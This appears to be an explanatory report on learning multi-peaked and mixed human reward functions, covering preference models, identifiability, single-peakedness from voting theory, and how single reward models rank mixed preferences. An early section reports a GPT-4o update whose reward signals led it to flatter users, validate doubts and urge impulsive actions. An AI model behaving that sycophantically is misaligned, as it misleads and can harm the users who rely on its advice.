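# Modelling human reward functions that have several modes, and learning new ones from few examples across related tasks

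## Reward functions, preference data and the meanings of multi-modal

A reward function assigns every outcome, answer or course of action a number that represents how much someone wants it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher total reward. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk. The robot gains reward for getting close to the object and loses reward for hitting an obstacle. Researchers define the function over either single steps or a whole trajectory, which is the full sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. For a chatbot, the function usually scores one answer to one prompt.

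Some reward functions are easy to write by hand, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss in chess. Most jobs are harder to specify. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with children in it and has to trade off many things at once. If the robot works from camera images, the programmer has to state all those trade-offs in terms of pixels. So developers often estimate the reward function from what people choose or do. The estimate, usually a neural network, is called a reward model.

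Training then pushes a system towards whatever the reward model scores highly, errors included. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case from April 2025. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT by rating their answers to prompts with several reward signals and making highly rated answers more likely. For one GPT‑4o update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI tentatively attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Offline tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. The trial measured much the same approval as the faulty signal, so it was poorly suited to catching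 the fault. OpenAI began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished.

In a later case, some of OpenAI's models brought up goblins and gremlins far too often. The company's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the fix included removing a "goblin-affine reward signal" from training. GPT‑5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

### Comparisons, rankings and demonstrations

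Most reward learning uses three kinds of data. In a comparison, a person picks one of two options. In a ranking, the person puts several options in order. In a demonstration, the person performs the task. Inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

A demonstration shows an action at every step, whereas a comparison shows only that a person preferred one option to another, so a learner may need a great many comparisons. But Bıyık points out that people often demonstrate badly. Steering a robot arm with many joints by remote control is difficult, and the resulting motion may look little like what the person wanted. Comparing two finished motions is much easier.

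People also answer inconsistently, so the learner needs a formula that links rewards to the probability of each answer. For comparisons the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Suppose A has reward 5 and B has reward 3. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 1/1.135 ≈ 0.88. With equal rewards the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 4 it is about 0.98. Fitting starts from the recorded answers and searches for the rewards that make them most probable.

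The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, describe it as a repeated choice. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on until nothing is left. For K options ranked a₁, a₂, … a_K, the probability of that order is

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \succ \dots \succ a_K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(a_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{r(a_j)}}$$

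If three options have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best one comes first with probability 0.67 and the middle one then beats the worst with probability 0.73, so the correct order has probability 0.49. The reverse order has probability 0.02. With two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

A demonstration is also a choice, from the enormous set of things the person could have done. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model it by making the probability of a trajectory ζ proportional to the exponential of its reward:

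$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{R(\zeta')}$$

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible trajectory, so the probabilities sum to one. A trajectory with 2 more units of reward than another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. With only two possible trajectories, this model also reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. They describe each route by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of those counts. They then look for a probability distribution over routes whose average counts match those of the real drivers. Many distributions meet this condition, so they choose the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond the match and has the exponential form above. Fitting raises the weight of any feature that drivers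 use more than the current model predicts, lowers the weight of any they use less, and stops when the averages agree. The formula is exact when each action has only one possible result, as on a road map. When results are random, they use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, because it sums over whole trajectories. An older approach applied the exponential rule separately at each junction. It gives the two routes that share a road 25% each and the third 50%, only because of where the roads fork.

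Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip held out of training, the model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the junction-by-junction approach gave 77.3%. This last difference from the model is statistically significant but small. They fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so if some drivers avoided motorways and others preferred them, the model could represent that difference only as noise around a shared preference.

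### What choices leave open

Adding 10 to every reward changes none of these probabilities. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between rewards, and in the other two formulas the factor e¹⁰ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The same is true in economists' models of consumer choice. Lecture slides from Choice Modelling Academy's *Decision rules* (2025) state it as a property of utility in general, and the statistics package Stata estimates one constant fewer than there are alternatives for this reason. Choices alone therefore cannot show that an option is good in an absolute sense, only how much better it is than another. Even "how much" depends on an assumption about noise. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the comparison formula with an extra number β that multiplies every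 reward and measures how steadily a person answers. A difference of 1 with β = 2 gives the same probability, 0.88, as a difference of 2 with β = 1, so no number of answers can distinguish them. The formulas above set β to 1, which amounts to measuring reward in units of that person's noise.

If someone picks A over B every time, the gap in reward between A and B could be any size, but under this noise model, picking A 88% of the time implies a gap of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with this kind of noise reveal the sizes of rewards, while perfectly consistent comparisons reveal mainly their order. The information about size is only as reliable as the noise model, though, and they note that real people rarely fit it exactly.

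Demonstrations determine the reward function even less precisely. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. If the bonuses are adjusted for discounting (counting later rewards for less), they cancel over a full trajectory except for a term that depends on the starting point. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions produce the same behaviour under the standard noisy models if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by redistributing reward among an action's possible results without changing the expected reward.

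A learner that only needs the best course of action in the environment where it was trained can usually tolerate the ambiguity. It matters when someone compares or adds up the rewards of different people. If Ann's fitted rewards are twice as spread out as Bob's, she may care twice as much, or she may just answer more consistently. A plain sum of the two gives her more weight either way.

### Three meanings of multi-modal

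In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution or, by extension, of any curve, so "multi-modal" means having several peaks. This report does not use the word in its other sense, which describes AI systems that handle both text and images. Even in the statistical sense, writers on reward learning apply the word to peaks of quite different things.

**A multi-peaked reward function** is one person's reward function with several separate local maxima over outcomes. Bıyık had people teach a robot a version of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different score. A shot at either of two targets is good, and a shot that lands between them is worse than both. Preferences about room temperature, by contrast, are usually single-peaked, because most people have one best setting and like the room less the further the temperature is from it. A reward function that is linear in the features of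 the shot cannot represent the golf preferences. Its maximum always lies near a corner of the area the robot can reach, so a robot using it kept proposing shots towards the edges, however the person had scored the targets.

**A multi-modal population** is a collection of people, contexts or labelling criteria whose reward functions fall into clusters. Myers and colleagues use the example of a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so other fruit may fall off. The top shelf has some space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of room but is for toys. Each person may have one clear favourite, but the favourites differ between people, so a single reward function fitted to everyone's answers mixes inconsistent preferences and the robot is likely to fail. Sorting the data by person does not fully solve this, because a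 usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry. Chatbots have the same problem at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

**A multi-modal posterior** represents an observer's beliefs after seeing the data, when those beliefs favour several quite different reward functions. If a dinner guest leaves one dish untouched and it contains both pork and peanuts, the host may suspect a rule against pork or an allergy to peanuts. Either is a better guess than a mild dislike of both. The guest has one definite preference, so the two modes reflect the host's uncertainty about it. Learners that see only a few demonstrations are often in the host's position. Xu and colleagues describe how hard it is to recover a good reward function unambiguously from so little data, especially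 with a flexible model such as a neural network.

These three are worth distinguishing because more data affects them differently. Offering the guest a peanut-free pork dish may remove the host's uncertainty. Asking a thousand more people about the banana would only make the clusters clearer. The golfer's eight peaks would also remain, and a learner needs a more flexible function to capture them. All three can occur at once, as when a learner is unsure which of two groups a new person belongs to and the reward functions of both groups have several peaks.

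The labels used in the literature are not much help in telling these meanings apart. Myers and colleagues use "multimodal reward function" for a mixture of several linear reward functions with unknown shares, where each answer comes from one of the functions. In the terms above, this mixture describes a population. Bıyık's golf example has a single reward function with several peaks, but his thesis puts it under another heading.

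### The order of the work

A team that suspects several modes first has to ask why the preferences might have several peaks or clusters, and whether a single reward model has already blurred them together. It then collects data, and the choice of questions matters because some sets of questions produce the same answers from quite different mixtures of people, and no later fitting can recover a distinction that the answers do not contain. Next, the team fits a model, which could be a flexible function for one person with several peaks, a small number of distinct functions for clear groups, or a position for each person in a shared space where tastes vary more gradually. If data from earlier people or tasks exist, the team can use meta-learning, which trains on many tasks so that a new reward function can be inferred from few examples. After checking the fitted model against held-out answers,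 the team has to decide what to optimise, which is partly a choice about whose preferences count when they conflict.

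## Why human preferences can have several peaks

The idea of a single-peaked preference comes from the study of voting. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black asked what a committee will decide when its members vote on a set of motions, and found that the outcome depends a lot on the shape of the members' preferences. If the motions are placed in order along a line, each member's preference can be drawn as a curve above it, higher where the member likes the motion more. In *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, Grofman defines a single-peaked curve as one whose slope changes sign at most once, from up to down. A curve that only rises or only falls also counts, with its peak at one end.

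The same condition can be written for a reward function r. If there are no ties, r is single-peaked along a line when, for any three options x, y and z with y between the other two,

$$r(y) > \min\{r(x),\, r(z)\}$$

The middle option is never the worst of the three. Someone whose favourite room temperature is 21°C may prefer 18°C to 25°C or the reverse, but never prefers both to 21°C.

Whether a ranking is single-peaked depends on the line along which the options are arranged. Any one person's ranking is single-peaked along some line, because the options can always be arranged from best to worst. So the condition restricts preferences only when the line is fixed in advance, as with temperature, or when several people have to share one. The extract from Duncan Black's original 1948 paper on the median voter theorem assumes an odd number of members and a shared ordering of the motions that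 makes every member's curve single-peaked.

### What a single peak buys

One of Black's examples is the legal school-leaving age, according to *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the paper (Vlek, 2009). Suppose five committee members have favourite ages of 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18. The median favourite is 16. If someone proposes 17, the three members who favour 14, 15 and 16 all vote against it, because each of their curves is falling beyond 16. The same three would vote against any higher age. The members who favour 16, 17 and 18 likewise defeat any lower age, so 16 beats every alternative.

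The general proof has the same steps. If n is odd, at least (n + 1)/2 of the n members have their peak at or below the median peak, so a majority prefers the median to anything above it. At least (n + 1)/2 also have their peak at or above the median, so a majority prefers the median to anything below it. When n is even, the two middle peaks can tie, and a chair has to decide.

The result depends only on the order of the peaks, not on the height or steepness of the curves, so nobody has to measure how much each member cares. Vlek adds that no member, or group of members, can get a result they like better by voting dishonestly. The member who wants 18 gains nothing by pretending to want 25, since the median stays at 16, and pretending to want 14 would lower it.

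Majority voting can fail to produce a winner when one voter's preferences have two peaks. Three people are choosing a school-leaving age of 14, 16 or 18. Ann prefers 14 to 16 to 18, and Bob prefers 16 to 18 to 14. Carol thinks that the extra schooling is worthwhile only if pupils stay long enough to finish a qualification, so she prefers 18, then 14, then 16, which gives her peaks at 14 and 18. Ann and Carol vote for 14 over 16, Ann and Bob vote for 16 over 18, and Bob and Carol vote for 18 over 14. Every option loses to another, although each person's ranking is consistent. Putting the options in a different order doesn't help, because whichever one is in the middle is somebody's last choice, and that person then has two peaks.

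Black thought that voting cycles, which leave no winner, were not unusual once preference curves could have several peaks. Real elections seem to produce cycles rarely, but this is weak evidence that voters' preferences are single-peaked, because voters whose preferences have several peaks can still agree. Three people with Carol's preferences, for example, would all vote for 18.

The median result also requires the options to differ along only one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) point out in *Aggregation and Social Choice*. Suppose three people are choosing the speed and temperature of a car, and each wants the result as close as possible to a personal favourite. On a chart, their favourites form a triangle. Wherever the current setting is, at least one side of the triangle doesn't pass through it, and moving the setting straight towards that side brings it closer to the favourites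 at both ends. Two of the three people will therefore always vote for some change, even though everyone has exactly one peak. Caplin and Nalebuff prove a weaker guarantee for options that differ along several dimensions. Under certain conditions on how preferences are spread, no rival can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite.

### Several peaks within one person

Some goods are useful only in combination. A photographer can buy a camera body from maker A or maker B, and a lens from either, but the lenses fit only their own maker's bodies. Say the all-A kit has reward 5, the all-B kit has reward 4, and either mixed kit has reward 0. Each matching kit is a local maximum, because swapping either part reduces the reward to 0. A reward function that adds a score for the body to a score for the lens cannot represent this preference. Any such function gives the two matching kits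 the same total reward as the two mixed kits, because both pairs contain the same bodies and lenses, but the totals here are 9 and 0.

Thresholds can produce two peaks even when only one quantity varies. Suppose floods in a town reach three metres, and a resident values full protection at 10 and the cost of each metre of wall at 1. The rewards for walls of zero, one, two, three and four metres are then 0, −1, −2, 7 and 6, with peaks at zero and three metres. A system that started with no wall and tried small changes would stay at zero, because the first metre lowers the reward.

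In *Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences*, Egan (2014) used purpose-designed national surveys to find evidence that many Americans have preferences of roughly this shape about public policy. When people think current policy is dealing badly with a problem, there are often credible alternatives both to the left and to the right of it. Many respondents preferred both to the moderate status quo. They wanted the government to "do something", and cared less about the direction. This pattern became more common when outside events made people more worried about a problem, and was less common on issues where people disagreed about the goal itself. So the public can be divided on an issue even if each person's preferences have only one peak.

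One person's preferences can also change with the situation. Myers and colleagues describe a timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry. This driver has a clear preference on any given trip. But if the driver prefers 50 km/h on ordinary days and 70 km/h when late, a log that omits the reason will show two preferred speeds, with 60 km/h rarely chosen. Myers and colleagues note that splitting such data by hand is not easy, because it is unclear which driving should count as timid and which as aggressive.

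*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything, like the hurry, that affects a person's answers but is not part of the reward model's input. Its examples include the day of the week and the month. A person comparing two dinner recipes may well choose soup in January and salad in July.

### Several peaks across people and datasets

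Hidden context also includes who is answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school pupils apply to university. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for students from low-income families. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most answers will be no. Both groups answer sensibly for themselves, but the grant matters far more to the low-income customers.

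Whether differences between people give a combined reward function several peaks depends on the shape of each person's reward function as well as on where their favourites are. Suppose Ann likes a room at 18°C and Bob likes it at 24°C, and assume that their rewards can be added. If each loses reward equal to the square of the distance from their favourite, the total is −36 at either favourite and −18 at 21°C, so the sum has one peak, at the compromise. If each instead has a reward of 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance in degrees, the total is about 1.03 at either favourite and 0.2 at 21°C. The sum now has two peaks, and the compromise is the lowest point between them. Ann and Bob each rank the temperatures the same way in both cases, so a vote or a simple ranking would not reveal the difference, which is how much each further degree matters to them once the room is far from their favourite.

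Economists who model consumer choice handle differences in taste in two main ways. A mixed logit model gives each consumer their own weights on attributes such as price and quality, drawn from a continuous distribution that is often bell-shaped. A latent-class model assumes consumers fall into a few classes and gives each class one set of weights. When tastes differ, either model can fit the data better than a single set of weights, so a better fit is good evidence that people differ but poor evidence that they form clusters. A mixed logit with a bell-shaped distribution has only one peak even when tastes are clustered, and a latent-class model will divide a smooth spread of tastes into classes if the analyst specifies more than one.

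Even when a population contains real groups, their preferences may not form separate peaks. If two equally large groups have preferences that follow bell curves with the same spread, the combined distribution has two peaks only when the groups' averages are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, if price sensitivity averages 1 in one group and 2 in the other, the combined distribution has two peaks when the standard deviation within each group is 0.4, but only one when it is 0.6.

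Labels can also form clusters when labellers share the same values but follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers that Anthropic collected. Raters had to prefer the more helpful and honest answer in one part of the data, and answers that did not go along with harmful requests in the other. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car, a detailed method could win under the first instruction and a refusal should win under the second. One rater could give both labels without changing their mind. If a team then merges the two parts and discards the instructions, the data look as though they came from people who disagree about whether chatbots should help with such requests.

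### The case that the peaks aren't real

Even if all of these examples are real, most of the peaks that appear in practice may be false, because small samples easily produce false peaks. Suppose a person is equally happy with three thermostat settings and compares each of them ten times with a fourth setting that is just as good, so that every answer is a coin toss. About one time in four, the middle setting will win fewer comparisons than either of its neighbours, and a chart of the results will show a dip between two peaks.

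A preference may also have several peaks because the options are ordered by a poorly chosen attribute. Suppose a person choosing among Myers and colleagues' three shelves would put the banana on the top shelf if possible, then the bottom shelf, and last the middle shelf, which is full. Height has little to do with what this person cares about. The preference has two peaks when the shelves are ordered by height, but only one when they are ordered from least to most free space (middle, top, bottom).

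More often, the data omit a feature that matters. Suppose someone is choosing a flat along a road out of a city, and scores each flat as 10 minus its distance to work in kilometres, minus twice its noise level.

| Distance to work (km) | Noise level | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |

This person's reward is a linear function that falls with distance from the office and with noise, so its single best point is a silent flat next to the office. Because a motorway crosses the road at 3 km, a team that recorded only distance would find one peak at 1 km and another at 5 km, and might conclude that this person would enjoy two kinds of life, one urban and one suburban. The models with and without noise also predict different rewards for a quiet flat at 3 km. The model with noise gives it 7, ahead of the flat at 5 km, while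 the model with distance alone gives it 1.

Election data show a similar effect. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, found that voters' preferences in two sets of ballots were far from single-peaked along any one line but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions. This partly supports the sceptic, but extra dimensions make the condition easier to meet. With enough of them, the options can be placed so that none lies between any two others, and the condition then rules out nothing. Black's guarantee about the median is also lost with just two dimensions, so a two-dimensional model offers little to anyone who wanted single peaks for the sake of that guarantee.

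A deeper weakness of the missing-feature argument is that it can never be disproved. Some feature always turns several peaks into one, because the reward itself would do so if used as a feature. In Bıyık's golf game, "the score of the target that the ball hits" makes the reward a straight line, but that score is exactly what the robot was trying to learn. So the argument is only interesting when someone can, as they easily can with motorway noise, name the feature beforehand, measure it without asking the person how good the option is, and use it to predict new answers.

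A genuine feature simplifies the reward function that a team has to fit, but it removes a peak from the actual choices only if somebody can change that feature. In the camera example, adding "the parts fit together" makes the photographer's reward linear, with most of the weight on that feature. Someone who owns the all-B kit and replaces one part at a time still has to pass through a useless kit to reach the better one. Likewise, the person looking for a flat cannot move the motorway.

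### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a team asks many people to choose between answers A and B, and half choose each. Everyone may be indifferent, two groups may have opposite preferences, or everyone may switch between two moods that favour different answers. The pooled total is 50% in every case, so the team has to look at who made each choice, and when, to distinguish these cases.

Asking the same people again distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose anyone with a preference picks their preferred answer 88% of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2. They then give the same answer twice with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, while an indifferent person does so only 50% of the time. Two people from the same group also agree 79% of the time and two from opposite groups 21%, so if the groups are equally large, two people picked at random agree 50% of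 the time. Moods can produce the same pattern within one person. If two opposite moods are equally common and change from day to day, a person repeats their answer 79% of the time when asked again within a few minutes, but only 50% of the time when asked on another day.

| Cause of the even split | Same person, minutes apart | Same person, another day | Two different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
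| Moods that change daily | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Two groups with opposite tastes | 79% | 79% | 50% |

This takes few extra questions when preferences are strong. With 30 repeated comparisons, the standard error around 50% is about 9 percentage points, so a true repeat rate of 79% can usually be distinguished from the 50% expected under indifference. Weak preferences are much harder to detect. Someone who picks their preferred answer only 60% of the time repeats an answer 52% of the time, which is almost the same as indifference. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent, so it helps to swap the order of the answers and put other questions in between.

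A mood also differs from noise in that it affects many choices together. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary noise can count as hidden context if each option's reward gets its own independent random error. A hurry instead pushes the driver towards higher speeds, shorter gaps and later braking all at once. If a person's unexpected answers on one day mostly point in the same direction, random error is a poor explanation.

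Recording the context of each choice lets a team test whether a specific factor explains the split. If the driver's preferred speeds form one cluster on late trips and another on ordinary ones, lateness accounts for the split. Similarly, if different instructions caused the split in the merged chatbot data, raters who followed the same instruction should mostly agree, and those who followed different ones should often disagree. If people still split evenly under one instruction, the instruction was not the cause. This test only works for factors that somebody thought to record, whereas repeated answers can reveal a mood that nobody has a name for.

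These comparisons between A and B cannot reveal two peaks in one person's stable preferences, because that requires a middle option. Suppose the school-leaving ages are again 14, 16 and 18. If the population is split between people who want pupils to leave as early as possible and those who want them to stay as long as possible, everyone prefers 16 to one of the extremes. About half will choose 14 over 16, and about half will choose 18 over 16. If everyone is like Carol, nearly everyone will choose each extreme over 16. The same person has to answer both questions, ideally more than once, because a mixture of groups and moods can produce any result between these two.

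## What a single reward model learns from mixed preferences, and how to detect the mixture

A single reward model trained on answers from people who want different things, with no record of who gave which answer, still gives each option one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how those scores rank the options.

In their analysis, a reward u(a, z) depends on the option a and on the hidden context z, which could be the person answering, their mood or the instructions they followed. In any one context, the person picks the option with the higher reward and tosses a coin if the two are equal, so all the apparent randomness comes from z. The reward model learns only from the overall share of comparisons in which a beats b:

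$$p(a,b)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[O(a,b,z)\big],\qquad O(a,b,z)=\begin{cases}1 & u(a,z)>u(b,z)\\ \tfrac12 & u(a,z)=u(b,z)\\ 0 & u(a,z)<u(b,z)\end{cases}$$

The Borda count of an option is its average chance of beating an option picked at random from the whole set 𝒜, where a comparison with itself counts as half a win:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

The Borda count takes its name from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks options by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover all pairs equally often, and a model that can give any option any reward.

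This happens because fitting adjusts each option's reward until the model predicts as many wins for that option as it actually had. Predicted wins rise with reward along the same curve for every option, so an option with more actual wins must get a higher reward.

The Borda count of an option a is also its average percentile across contexts. Its percentile in each context is the share of options it beats in that context's ranking. The Borda count therefore reflects how many options a person puts below a, but not how strongly the person prefers a to those options.

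### When the ranking matches average reward

In the Pell Grant example, 80% of the chatbot's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the grant. Suppose that mentioning it lowers each of these customers' reward by 1 unit and raises each low-income customer's reward by 10. Mentioning it then raises the average reward, or expected utility, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But only 20% of comparisons favor mentioning it, so the fitted model gives it a score of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, relative to leaving it out. The score would be the same if mentioning the grant raised each low-income customer's reward by 1,000 units.

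Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which Borda count and expected utility rank options in the same order. The rankings agree if the deviations of each option's reward from its average across contexts are independent across options and all follow the same distribution, one in which small differences in average reward change how often one option is preferred to another. An annotator who misjudges every answer by a separate random amount meets this condition. The Pell Grant customers don't, because the deviation is large for the answer that mentions the grant and zero for the one that omits it. Groups will usually break the condition, since knowing someone's group reveals something about their rewards for many options at once.

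Majorities outvoting minorities is only one of the problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options in which most people prefer the option with higher expected utility in every pair, but the Borda count still gets the order wrong.

| Share of people | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Average reward** | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
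| **Borda count** | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, but B beats C with 90%, and that large win puts B above A in the ranking. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, under which an option can beat every other one head to head and still not come first. If the team removed C from the data, A would come first. So the order of two chatbot answers can depend on which other answers the team included.

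People can also gain by answering dishonestly. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would win. Black's median rule prevents this kind of gain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two populations in which option A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, option B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so B is better on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so A is better on average. If people answer without noise, both populations split evenly between A and B, so the data are identical.

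Noise helps, surprisingly. If each person in these two populations answers according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own rewards, B wins about 61% of the time in the first population and 39% in the second, because people with strong preferences now answer more consistently than people with weak ones. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this noisier setting. They put each person's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them by the steadiness factor β. They then ask how much average reward a method can lose in the worst case. With one comparison per person, the best achievable average can exceed what any method delivers by a factor of at least

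$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

With β = 5, this factor is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average reward. With β = 1, the factor is only 1.08. The same limit applies to Borda count even when each person answers many questions. As β falls, people's choices become closer to linear in the difference in reward, so the share of wins becomes a better measure of average reward. This improvement depends on everyone answering with the same consistency.

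### Does one model average to the middle?

A single reward model tends to give a divisive answer an intermediate score, but that doesn't mean it gives the compromise answer the highest one. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes a model that gives an average value to an answer that some people find appropriate and others don't. Single reward models are often criticised for averaging people's differences away. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, warns that a single reward fitted to judgements from many cultures "would average those cultures away" and could return a rule that none of them holds.

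Suppose the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two equally large groups of people have ideals at 0.25 and 0.75. Each person prefers the option closer to their ideal and answers without noise. For the average-reward column below, each person also loses reward equal to the squared distance between the option and their ideal.

| Option | Borda count | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.313 |
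| 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.063 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.313 |

Both groups prefer 0.25 to every option below it, and they split evenly over every option above it. The count for 0.25 is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. The midpoint splits the groups against almost every other option, so its count is 0.5. An unrestricted reward model would rank the two ideals joint first, and a system that maximised the model's reward would give one group its favourite, although the midpoint has the best average reward across the groups.

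*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) has a smaller example of the same kind, in which a model can't tell three types of query apart and has to use the same strategy for all of them. The strategy with the highest total reward is second-best for every type, but Borda count selects one that is best for two types and worst for the third.

The middle also wins under some conditions. If the team restricts the reward function to a single quadratic hump, the best fit in the two-ideals example peaks at 0.5, because the data are symmetrical and the extreme options win least often. The best-fitting straight line would be flat. Real reward models fall somewhere between these restricted cases and the unrestricted one. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that in practice the learner sees only a sparse sample of comparisons and has to fit a function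 that generalises across prompts, both of which obscure the Borda rule. A small or heavily smoothed network may well merge two peaks into one.

Noisy answers also favour the middle. If people in the example choose between squared-distance rewards with Bradley–Terry noise, and pick their own ideal over the midpoint 65% of the time, the midpoint's Borda count is about 0.61 and each ideal's is about 0.51. The ideals overtake the midpoint only when people pick their own ideal over it about 95% of the time. The result also depends on the range of options. If the options were spread evenly from −1 to 2 and people answered without noise, every option from 0.25 to 0.75 would have the same count, 0.83. So "averages to the middle" reasonably describes a rigid model or a noisy dataset, but not Bradley–Terry training in general.

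A single reward model trained on mixed preferences can learn to follow some criteria and often go against others. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) merged comparisons of chatbot answers made under nine different criteria, removed the pairs on which every criterion agreed, and trained one reward model on the rest. In tests, the model agreed with the labels for humour 88% of the time and with those for linguistic creativity 87% of the time, but agreement was only 42% for factual accuracy and 33% for scientific rigour. Random guessing would give 50%. Each test had only about 50 to 100 comparisons, so the 42% could be chance, but the 33% probably isn't.

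*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that a single reward model preserves an order on which all the hidden contexts agree. Its argument is that if a is better than b in every context, then in each context a beats b and everything that b beats, so a has the higher Borda count. The same argument contradicts *AllotNet*'s claim that Borda count can rank a dominated option highest, if "dominated" means worse than some other option in every context.

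### Measuring the spread of rewards

Mixed preferences also leave a single model with prediction error that more data can't remove. Suppose half of people pick A over B 88% of the time and the other half do so 12% of the time. Let the penalty for a prediction be the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. The best single prediction is 50%, with an average penalty of 0.69. Knowing each person's group would reduce the average penalty to 0.37.

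Shen and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this sort, which they call an irreducible error. It bounds the extra error relative to a predictor that knows which group each person belongs to. The proof uses only the fact that the prediction is the same for every group, so the bound also applies to a model containing several reward functions when it predicts a choice without knowing the person's group. The bound measures disagreement by averaging each group's choices over pairs of answers before comparing the groups. If both answers in a pair come independently from the same chatbot and appear in random order, every group's average is exactly one half and the bound is zero, even though there can still be a loss on a particular pair, as in the A and B example.

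A high penalty isn't enough to identify a mixture, though, because people who were indifferent between A and B would also produce a penalty of 0.69. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more informative method, distributional preference learning, which gives each option a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. The spread is meant to represent variation across hidden contexts rather than a shortage of data, so it may remain above zero even with unlimited answers.

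They test two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives option a a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). If a person prefers a to b, the loss for that comparison is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

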